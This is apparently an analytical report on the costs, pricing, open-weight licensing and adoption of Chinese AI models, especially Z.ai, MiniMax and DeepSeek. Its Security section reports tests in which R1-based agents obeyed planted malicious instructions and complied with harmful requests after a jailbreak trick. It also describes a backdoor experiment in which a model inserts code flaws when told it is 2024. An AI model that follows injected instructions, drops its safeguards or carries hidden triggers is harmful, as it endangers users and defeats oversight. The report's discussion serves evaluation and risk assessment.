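Losses were larger in 2025, though China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026) overstates in its headline how much cash the companies were using. MiniMax's $402 million loss in the first half of 2025 included a $254 million non-cash charge for a rise in the value of its investors' preferred shares.

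Gross margins can also make a developer look more profitable than it is, because they exclude computing recorded as a selling cost. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai recorded 20.6 million yuan of computing this way, compared with 35.8 million as a cost of serving customers. If all selling costs in 2026 were for computing and were deducted from gross profit, Z.ai would still have made a small gross profit, while MiniMax would have made a small loss.

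MiniMax's margin on its API also seems to have fallen sharply. China Innovation Watch puts it at 69.4% for the first nine months of 2025, when API and other business services brought in 29% of revenue. In the first half of 2026, those services brought in 63% of revenue, and the company's overall margin was 17.9%. Unless its consumer apps lost money on their sales, the margin on business services was at most about 28%.

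### Research money goes mostly on computing

Computing services made up 71.8% of Z.ai's research costs in the first half of 2025, or 1,145 million yuan out of 1,595 million. Staff pay made up 17%, and outside services such as data cleaning and model testing about 3%. In 2022, before the company began training on a large scale, computing made up only 17% of these costs.

Neither MiniMax nor Z.ai gives the same breakdown for 2026, but their total wage bills limit how much they could have spent on research staff. At each company, pay for all employees equalled 23% of research costs, so at least 77% of those costs went on something other than pay. MiniMax says its research costs more than doubled mainly because it used more cloud computing for training.

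Z.ai and MiniMax rent most of their computing power. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports that MiniMax has no training clusters of its own and has used cloud suppliers in China and Singapore. Z.ai's five largest suppliers in 2025 were all cloud companies. Renting lets a developer expand without buying chips, but leaves it exposed to shortages. Z.ai's prepayments, mostly for computing, rose from 116 million yuan at the end of 2025 to 1,244 million six months later, probably because it had to pay in advance to secure capacity.

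Electricity is a small part of these bills. In Epoch AI's cost model, a data centre costs about 3% more to run at average EU electricity prices than at Chinese prices. If MiniMax's suppliers had paid EU prices and passed on the full increase, MiniMax would have paid about $10 million more for computing over the half-year. Its research costs rose by 17 times that amount in a year.

Developers now spend much of their research money on the later stages of training. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same design and number of parameters as GLM-5.2 and differs only in a month of extra training on long tasks. In the company's own coding test, the new model completed over 50% more tasks. Z.ai also uses models to write training problems, attempt them and check the answers, which uses computing power before the new model earns any revenue.

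### Grants are small and share sales are large

MiniMax and Z.ai both disclosed their government grants when they listed, according to ChinaTalk, but their 2026 announcements don't show grants separately. Companies often record grants as "other income", which came to $8.0 million at MiniMax and 41 million yuan (about $6 million) at Z.ai. Even if all of this income were grants, it would equal 2.7% of MiniMax's research costs and 1.9% of Z.ai's. Most of Z.ai's was probably interest, since the company attributes the increase in this income to larger bank deposits.

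The total could be somewhat higher, because accounting rules let a company subtract a grant from the cost it covers, and a compute voucher may appear only as a lower bill. Z.ai also had 173 million yuan of deferred income on its balance sheet, which in Chinese accounts often consists of grants not yet counted as income. If all of it were grants, it would pay for about two weeks of the company's research.

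Share sales have raised far more. In July 2026, Z.ai sold new shares for 27.2 billion yuan (about $4 billion), enough to fund more than six years of research at its current rate of spending. MiniMax raised about $2 billion the same month from shares and convertible bonds, enough to fund its research for more than three years. Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reports that Z.ai plans a second listing and that MiniMax is considering one.

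Z.ai sold only about 4% of the company for its $4 billion, while Mistral sold as much as 14% for €3 billion two months later. This cheap capital is a much larger advantage than the grants, but it depends on investors' confidence, which they can lose faster than a government can cancel a programme.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million counted

These accounts are hard to square with the most famous figure in Chinese AI. In its technical report on V3, published in December 2024, DeepSeek put the cost of training the model at $5.576 million. It reached this figure by multiplying the chip-hours by an assumed rent:

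2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The first stage, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 2.664 million of those hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the final refinement took 5,000. The whole run would have taken about 57 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800 chips.

DeepSeek said in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries, data and the price of the chips, which the company bought rather than rented. Many news reports still presented $5.6 million as the cost of developing the model, and some compared it with the billions American companies spend in total.

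Later estimates of DeepSeek's total spending are hundreds of times higher than $5.6 million. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. It estimated that their servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. These are outside estimates, and High-Flyer used some of the equipment for trading. But even a fraction of that hardware would cost far more than $5.6 million.

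American companies also spend much less on a single training run than on research as a whole. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Amodei was arguing for tighter export controls and had reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but comparing V3 with Sonnet is fairer than comparing it with a company's entire budget. V3 was still several times cheaper to train, largely because of its design.

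### Running only part of the model

An ordinary, or "dense", model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups called experts. For each token, a small component called a router selects a few experts, and the model uses only those.

Producing a token takes roughly two operations for each parameter in use. For Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, which uses 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters at a time, the saving is:

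- A dense model of the same size: 2 × 320 billion = 640 billion operations per token.
- GLM-5.3-Flash: 2 × 18 billion = 36 billion operations per token.

The model needs about one-eighteenth as much computing as a dense model with 320 billion parameters. It is probably not as good as that dense model would be, but it is usually much better than a dense model with 18 billion.

The method doesn't reduce the memory needed to hold the model. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3-Flash would need three H200 chips just to store its weights. The method is most efficient when many people use the model at once, because their requests keep all the experts in use. A popular service in Beijing therefore benefits more than a small company in Lyon or Osaka that runs the same model for its own staff.

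The mixture-of-experts design also makes training cheaper. Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, took about 30.8 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, one-eleventh as many as Llama, and was trained on a similar amount of text. The design can therefore account for nearly all of the difference in chip-hours.

The same method gives a rough cost for GLM-5.3-Flash. The computing needed for the first stage of training is proportional to the parameters in use times the training tokens. GLM-5.3-Flash uses 18 billion parameters at a time, and Z.ai says it trained the model on about 30 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two gives almost the same result as V3's 37 billion × 14.8 trillion. At DeepSeek's assumed rent and efficiency, that stage would have cost a little over $5 million, less than 2% of what Z.ai spent on research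 in half a year.

Mixture of experts was invented outside China, and Mistral was one of the first companies to release a strong open-weight model of this kind. Its Mixtral model, released in December 2023, used about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters, or 28%, for each token. DeepSeek and Z.ai have cut that share to less than 6%. Other developers can do the same, although training such a model well takes experience.

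### Cheaper attention over long texts

Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. In its standard form, the model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so a text 100 times as long needs about 10,000 times as many comparisons. This makes AI agents expensive to run, because they work with long files.

GLM-5.3-Flash combines two cheaper methods. With sparse attention, each token looks closely at only a limited number of earlier ones. DeepSeek set the limit at 2,048 when it introduced its version in September 2025. For a text of a million tokens, the saving at that limit is:

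- Standard attention: about 500 billion comparisons in each layer of the model.
- Sparse attention: about 2 billion.

The saving in computation is less than 240-fold because the model first has to scan the whole text to select which tokens to use. That scan takes much less computation per token than full attention. For a text of 2,000 tokens, there is no saving.

Linear attention, the other method, keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each new token. The work per token stays the same however long the text gets, but the summary loses detail. Z.ai says that combining the two methods makes long texts much cheaper to process without reducing the model's accuracy on them.

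Developers have passed some of the savings on to customers. DeepSeek cut its API prices by more than half when it introduced sparse attention. Z.ai charges a tenth as much for GLM-5.3-Flash as for GLM-5.2, and says the cheaper model also performs better. Price cuts may not match the fall in costs, since a company may accept a lower margin on a new product to attract users.

### Lower salaries

Lower pay is a weak explanation for low prices. Average pay across all employees, including shares, works out at about $146,000 a year at Z.ai and $243,000 at MiniMax. Without shares, it is about $120,000 and $143,000. Leading researchers earn much more.

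Leading American developers pay more than this, but European and Japanese ones may not. Z.ai's average pay is about €127,000, or 23.5 million yen, which would be good pay for an engineer in Paris or Tokyo. Doubling everyone's pay at both Chinese companies would raise their total spending by only about 15%.

Staff costs also depend on the number of employees. The two companies together have about 1,550. A European developer with a large sales force and separate teams for many countries could spend more on staff even if it paid each employee less.

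### Price wars and who pays for them

DeepSeek set off a price war on 6 May 2024, when it released its V2 model at $0.14 per million input tokens, a fifth to a tenth of the usual price in China. According to China Innovation Watch, Alibaba cut the price of one of its Qwen models from $1.10 to $0.07 within days, and ByteDance offered a small model at $0.04. By January 2025, average prices had fallen 92%.

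Alibaba and ByteDance could afford low prices because they have large profits from other businesses. A cheap model may also bring Alibaba customers who then pay for its other cloud services. Z.ai had no such business, and its gross margin on cloud services fell from 31% in 2023 to 3.4% in 2024, and to just below zero in the first half of 2025.

DeepSeek may not have needed a subsidy. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's principle was neither to lose money nor to make huge profits. In March 2025, DeepSeek published figures for one day of its service:

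- It used an average of 1,814 H800 chips, which would have cost $87,072 to rent at $2 an hour.
- It would have earned $562,027 if it had charged its R1 price for every token.

DeepSeek's real income was much lower, because it gave some services away, charged less for V3 and offered discounts at night. But about 15% of that theoretical revenue would have covered the chips. DeepSeek chose which day to publish, and the calculation leaves out research and staff. The calculation is still good evidence that an efficient developer could sell tokens very cheaply without losing money on each one.

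The price war eased in 2026 as computing became scarce. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* reports that Z.ai raised prices by 30% in February and ended its discounts for new customers. MiniMax also raised its API prices, according to Caixin Global. By late August, Z.ai's average API price had roughly doubled since the start of the year while use had grown more than 40-fold, so customers were willing to pay more than 2025 prices.

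Z.ai's margin rose less than these changes would suggest. In 2025, direct costs took about 81% of its API revenue, leaving a margin of about 19%. If its price per token then doubled and its cost per token fell by 80%, as the company says, the margin should have risen to about 92%, but it was 24.6% in the first half of 2026. Some of these changes may have come after June, and heavy users on fixed subscriptions may have held the margin down. Until the company publishes its second-half accounts, the 80% figure is weak evidence of how cheaply it can serve a typical customer.

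Prices may now be falling again. Mo and Baptista of Reuters reported on 31 August that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were cutting theirs. A European or Japanese developer that matches the cuts also needs investors or a parent company willing to pay for its research.

### Distillation

A developer can collect millions of worked solutions in mathematics or coding from a stronger model, remove the wrong ones, and train its own model to reproduce the rest. It then needs fewer people to write examples, and its model needs less training by trial and error.

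DeepSeek measured the effect of distillation in January 2025, using its own R1 as the teacher. It trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, and the model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same Qwen model solved 47.0% after large-scale training by trial and error, which took far more computing. Distillation can thus produce a better small model for less money if a stronger model already exists, but it is less useful for overtaking that stronger model.

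On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters's November article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

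An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side has published an estimate of how much money distillation has saved.

Model outputs are cheap to buy. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, at $25 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $650,000, less than MiniMax spent on research every ten hours in the first half of 2026. They could have been worth many times that price if the alternative was to pay experts to write them or use MiniMax's own computing to find them.

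Distillation lowers prices only indirectly, by letting a smaller model do the work of a larger one or by reducing the research costs that a developer eventually has to recover. It doesn't make a model of a given size cheaper to run. Research is still expensive, and MiniMax and Z.ai each spent about $300 million on it in six months. European and Japanese developers can also use distillation without breaking an American company's terms, because DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows anyone to train other models on R1's outputs.

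## Who gains when Chinese companies publish their model weights?

Most of the direct gain goes to the companies that run and adapt the models, wherever they are. A Chinese model in a Frankfurt or Osaka data centre uses local electricity and mostly American chips, and its developer may earn nothing from it. Businesses in Europe and Japan can use the models cheaply, but Mistral and other local developers have to compete with models that their customers can download for free. The Chinese developers gain API customers, a reputation and recruits. But some of them tightened their licences in 2026, and the highest-scoring Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, is closed.

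### What a release contains and what the licence allows

A release normally includes the weights, a file describing the model's structure, the software that splits text into tokens, and a licence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Without that information, a company can't rebuild the model or check what data it was trained on.

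DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use as long as users keep the copyright notice. Many Chinese developers then adopted MIT or the similar Apache 2.0, according to the newsletter Interconnects. In 2026 Google and Meta moved to Apache 2.0, while the leading Chinese developers adopted stricter terms. The table also draws on the consultancy IntuitionLabs for the GLM models and on the blog post *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?* from Old Zhang's AI Learning for MiniMax M2.7.

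| Model | Licence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | Keep the copyright notice |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's own | Large companies that sell access to it need a security review if group revenue exceeds $10 billion a year |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Companies that sell inference or fine-tuning need a commercial agreement |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax's own | Agreement needed above a revenue threshold, some uses banned |
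| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax's own | No commercial use without written permission |
| MiniMax-M4 | Weights not published | Access through MiniMax's service |

Most of these conditions affect cloud companies more than ordinary users. A German manufacturer that runs GLM-5.3 for its own staff doesn't need the review. Permissive licences are also still common. TMTPost reported in August that more than 80% of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters had fairly permissive ones.

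Other developers besides MiniMax also hold back their best work. Alibaba published many Qwen models but sold Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max only through its own services. ByteDance has done the same with its main Doubao models, and Baidu launched Ernie 5.0 as a closed model in November 2025, five months after publishing Ernie 4.5.

### How a developer earns from a free model

Most customers would rather pay for an API than run a large model themselves. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it fits on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the server costs $576 a day. Z.ai's blended price is $0.90 per million tokens, so a company would need to process about 640 million tokens a day before renting the server became cheaper. It would also need staff to keep the server running.

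Z.ai's accounts show that a company can publish its weights and still sell API access. Z.ai published most of its recent models under the MIT licence, yet API services brought in most of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and demand kept growing after it raised prices. It might have sold even more if nobody else could host its models.

Alibaba also earns money by renting computing power to companies that use Qwen. It has data centres in Frankfurt and Tokyo, so it can serve European and Japanese customers without using Chinese electricity.

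Gains in recruitment and reputation are harder to measure. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that closed models give only temporary protection against competitors, and that publishing work earns engineers respect and attracts talent. Published weights also let foreigners test a model from a developer little known abroad without having to trust its servers.

Outsiders improve the models too. Programmers who speed up DeepSeek's models on Nvidia hardware save money for every host, including DeepSeek. But improvements that a company makes for its own use usually stay private. Wu contrasts open-weight models with solar panels and batteries, where the supply chain and the experience stayed in China. He argues that much of the learning from open weights goes to whoever adapts the model.

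The chip shortage is probably another motive for publishing weights. A developer with too few chips to serve users worldwide can still become well known by letting foreign companies run its model on their own chips.

### Is open release a state strategy?

The Chinese government has promoted openness for years. Osaji traces the policy to the national AI plan of 2017, which made open sharing one of four basic principles, and to a 2024 foreign ministry programme to share models and expertise with developing countries. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, which he had not attended before, and promised to support open-source models and provide AI as an "international public good". In Green European Journal, Düh counts open weights among four pillars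 of China's AI strategy.

The chairmen of the two US House committees make a stronger claim in their November 2026 report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee. The report quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining low-cost exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" to create lasting dependence. The chairmen see the stricter licences as a sign that developers have begun to profit from this dependence.

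These documents show that the government wants Chinese models to spread, but not that it makes companies publish them. The German technology site The Decoder reports that Baidu's chief executive argued for closed models until competition from free ones changed the company's course in June 2025. That was eight years after the national plan. MiniMax kept M4 closed even though Xi had just promised to support openness. Companies seem to publish weights when it helps their business, with official encouragement. Lim and Wen likewise write that the openness of Chinese models is not necessarily a geopolitical design.

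The government may also limit openness. The chairmen cite reports that it has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Such restrictions would be consistent with its controls on travel by AI staff, but would make it harder for the models to spread.

### How widely people use the models

The table gives the main measures of adoption. Qwen's download figures come from *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body. The number of derived models comes from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Hugging Face is the main website for sharing models. The token counts for OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to many models, come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and its spending figures come from 陈's *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle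 bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026).

| Measure | Chinese models | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, 2026 to mid-August | Qwen: 2,045 million | Google: 418 million, Meta: 227 million |
| Models derived from Qwen, November | More than 170,000 | – |
| OpenRouter tokens, 16–22 November | At least 111 of 210 trillion | American models in the top nine: 19 trillion |
| OpenRouter spending on writing software, November | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 10.1% | Claude Opus 5.5: 22% |

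Downloads count copies of files. A program that fetches a model every time it starts can add thousands of downloads, while a company that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds only one. Most downloads are also of very small models. According to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all past downloads where the model's size is known, and models with over 100 billion account for only 1%. Download totals therefore show little about how much Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 is used.

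Alibaba's own figure of more than 3 billion downloads includes those from other platforms, such as China's ModelScope. Fortune (2026) reports that these downloads took place over six months, but CCPIT calls the figure a cumulative total. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙) reports that Chinese models from all developers made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the spring, more than American models.

**Derived models** show that people are working with the weights, but many are just copies converted to another file format or compressed to fit a smaller computer. Qwen's models had 151,448 derivatives in the summer and Google's had 82,506, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen, perhaps because it also counts derivatives on other platforms.

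**Tokens on OpenRouter** measure real use. Six Chinese models in the top nine processed 53% of all tokens that week, and counting smaller Chinese models would raise the share. But Yicai Global notes that the figures exclude use through developers' own APIs, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and companies' own servers. OpenRouter's customers also like to switch between models, so they are more likely than most users to pick the cheapest.

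Large volumes don't bring in much money at low prices. One version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 65 trillion tokens in the week. At the model's blended peak price of $0.18 per million tokens, that would bring in about $12 million, or about half that at off-peak prices, shared between DeepSeek and anyone else who hosts the model. Anthropic's Claude took the largest share of spending on coding, the platform's biggest category.

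### Users and local models in Europe and Japan

The global counts don't show how much of this use is European or Japanese. Mozilla's 2026 developer survey gives some indication, though it covers open models from every country. Worldwide, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones. Closed models were ahead only in Western Europe and South America. Open models reached production less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. Mozilla attributes this gap to a lack of good tools, not a lack of ability.

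Some European companies offer Chinese models to their customers. The French cloud companies OVHcloud and Scaleway added Qwen models to their services in 2025. The Swiss company Proton launched its privacy-focused assistant Lumo in July 2025 using models that included OpenHands 32B, a programming model built on Qwen.

Developers in both regions have also used Chinese weights as the starting point for their own models:

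| Model | Developer | Starting point | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 4.5B v3 (2025) | SpeakLeash and the Cyfronet computing centre, Poland | Qwen2.5 | More Polish text, and tokens suited to Polish |
| DeepSeek R1 Slim (2025) | Multiverse Computing, Spain | DeepSeek R1 | About 55% smaller, with less political censorship |
| ABEJA-Qwen2.5-32b-Japanese (2025) | ABEJA, Japan | Qwen2.5 | More Japanese text |
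| ELYZA-Thinking-1.0-Qwen-32B (2025) | ELYZA, Japan | Qwen2.5 | Step-by-step reasoning in Japanese |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B-Japanese (2025) | CyberAgent, Japan | A Qwen model trained on R1's answers | Reasoning in Japanese |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 (2026) | Rakuten, Japan | DeepSeek V3 | More Japanese training |

Japan's effort to develop its own AI depends in part on Chinese open-weight models. Rakuten had support from GENIAC, the government's programme for domestic AI, and presented its model as Japan's largest. The case drew attention because the file describing the model's structure showed that it was a version of DeepSeek V3. Turing's image models, also built with GENIAC money, use Qwen.

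American companies have given more detail about how they use Chinese models, because the House committees questioned them. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

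### Where the advantage goes

Who benefits depends on where the model runs:

| How a German or Japanese company uses the model | Electricity | Chips | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| API served from China | Chinese | Nvidia and Chinese | The Chinese developer |
| API from a European or Japanese cloud company | Local | Mostly Nvidia | The cloud company, and the developer if its licence requires payment |
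| The company's own servers | Local | Mostly Nvidia | Hardware and power suppliers |

China's electricity price can lower what the user pays only in the first case. Even then, the saving is about one cent per million tokens compared with average EU electricity prices, and the developer may keep it. A Chinese developer's API may also run on rented servers in Singapore or elsewhere outside China, in which case it uses no Chinese electricity.

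Local power prices matter little to a company that hosts the model itself. Excluding cooling, electricity for a server with eight H200s costs about 45 cents an hour more at the Osaka tariff than at average Chinese prices. That difference is less than 2% of the $24 hourly rent assumed above.

The saving on training is far larger. Z.ai spent about $317 million on research in half a year, and anyone can download the resulting GLM-5.3-Flash. Z.ai used about 30 trillion tokens for the first stage of training, which would have cost a little over $5 million at the chip rental price DeepSeek assumed. If a Japanese company trained the model further on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text, it would need about one three-hundredth of that computing, which would cost under $20,000. Failed attempts, data and staff would cost much more, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of developing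 such a model from scratch.

Published weights help developers such as Mistral but also let other companies undercut them on price. Mistral can study Chinese designs, and the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka pointed out that Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has nearly the same structure as DeepSeek V3. But Mistral has to recover its training costs, while a cloud company that hosts GLM-5.3-Flash can charge little more than it pays for hardware and power. Huxiu described a Mistral customer that switched to Chinese models on European servers.

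Europe and Japan as a whole could still gain, because many more companies there use models than develop them. But the benefit goes to banks, manufacturers and software firms, while the regions' few model developers bear the loss. If those developers stopped making models, their customers would depend on foreign companies for every new one.

### Censored answers

Running a model locally doesn't remove what it learned in training. In the American government's tests, described earlier, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives much more often than American models did. In Japan, the senior politician Itsunori Onodera told parliament in early 2025 that DeepSeek had described the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, as Chinese territory. Although this was a single answer rather than a systematic test, it shows why the issue matters to a Japanese school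 or public office.

Political training can also affect non-political work. The American security company CrowdStrike ran the downloadable version of R1 on its own computers and asked it to write software. The programs had serious security flaws in 19% of cases when the requests contained no political terms, and in 27.2% when a request said the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably a side effect of training rather than deliberate sabotage.

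Developers can reduce these effects by retraining the models. Perplexity did so with R1 in 2025, and Multiverse later compressed the same model and removed much of its political censorship. Multiverse tested the result on about 25 sensitive questions, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge the answers, and reported that they were comparable to those of Western models. The test was small, and a retrained model could still give slanted answers on subjects that weren't tested. Slanted political answers matter much less for tasks such as sorting invoices or translating manuals.

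### Security

The same American government tests, from September 2025, also measured how easily outsiders could misuse DeepSeek's models. AI agents that used R1 were 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they read. When testers used a common trick to get round safety training, R1 complied with 94% of clearly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These results are more than a year old, and they are evidence of weak safeguards, not of a hidden purpose. A company can limit the damage by restricting which files and systems its agents can reach.

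Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer could hide behaviour that ordinary tests miss, but not that any Chinese developer has done so. The same risk exists with closed American models, whose weights customers can't inspect.

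The House chairmen also worry about criminals. They report that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026 with a Chinese hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model. They also say an American developer found Zhipu's newest open model about as good at building cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Zhipu had delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of this risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). Such attacks are a good argument against publishing the weights of very capable models, but European and Japanese banks can't protect themselves from them by refusing to use Chinese models.

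### Dependence on the next release

A company that has downloaded a model under the MIT licence can keep using it, whatever the developer or the Chinese government does later. Unlike customers of a closed model, it can also switch to another host. When DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, as Mozilla reports, customers could move to someone else's servers.

But the copy gets out of date, and its developer may not publish the weights of its next model. Switching also takes work. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. Companies can prepare by regularly testing alternatives, and they have more to choose from than a year ago. 凤凰网 lists new open models from Mistral, Meta, Nvidia and the American companies Thinking Machines and Reflection in autumn 2026.

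### Data protection and official limits

Most of the official limits in Europe and Japan apply to DeepSeek's app and online service, which send users' data to China:

| Authority | Date | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Italian data protection authority | January 2025 | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data |
| Japanese government | February 2025 | Warned ministries about using DeepSeek because it stores data in China |
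| Berlin data protection commissioner | June 2025 | Asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app from their German stores |
| Czech government | July 2025 | Banned DeepSeek's products from state administration |

Some Japanese companies went further on their own. In February 2025, Japanese media reported that Toyota, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and SoftBank had banned or restricted employees' use of DeepSeek.

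Local hosting resolves most of these concerns. The Czech cybersecurity agency exempted from its warning open models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers. The House chairmen also accept that hosting a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

European law still applies to a model that runs in Frankfurt. In December 2024, the EU's data protection authorities said that companies using someone else's model should check whether its developer had unlawfully trained it on personal data. This check is difficult when the developer hasn't disclosed its training data.

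The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork, but under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, models whose licences restrict commercial use don't qualify. Kimi K3 therefore probably isn't exempt, while GLM-5.3-Flash might be. A company that adapts a model usually takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Japanese-language example above would use well under 1%.

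The House chairmen want tougher limits in the United States. According to Smalley, they recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American alternatives. Chinese industry experts told Global Times that the committees' inquiry was politically motivated and that such actions would raise costs for American companies and consumers (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026). The chairmen's proposals, if adopted, could also affect European and Japanese companies. A software firm in Munich or Tokyo that supplies American federal contractors might have to remove Qwen from its products, even if it runs the model at home and sends no data to China.
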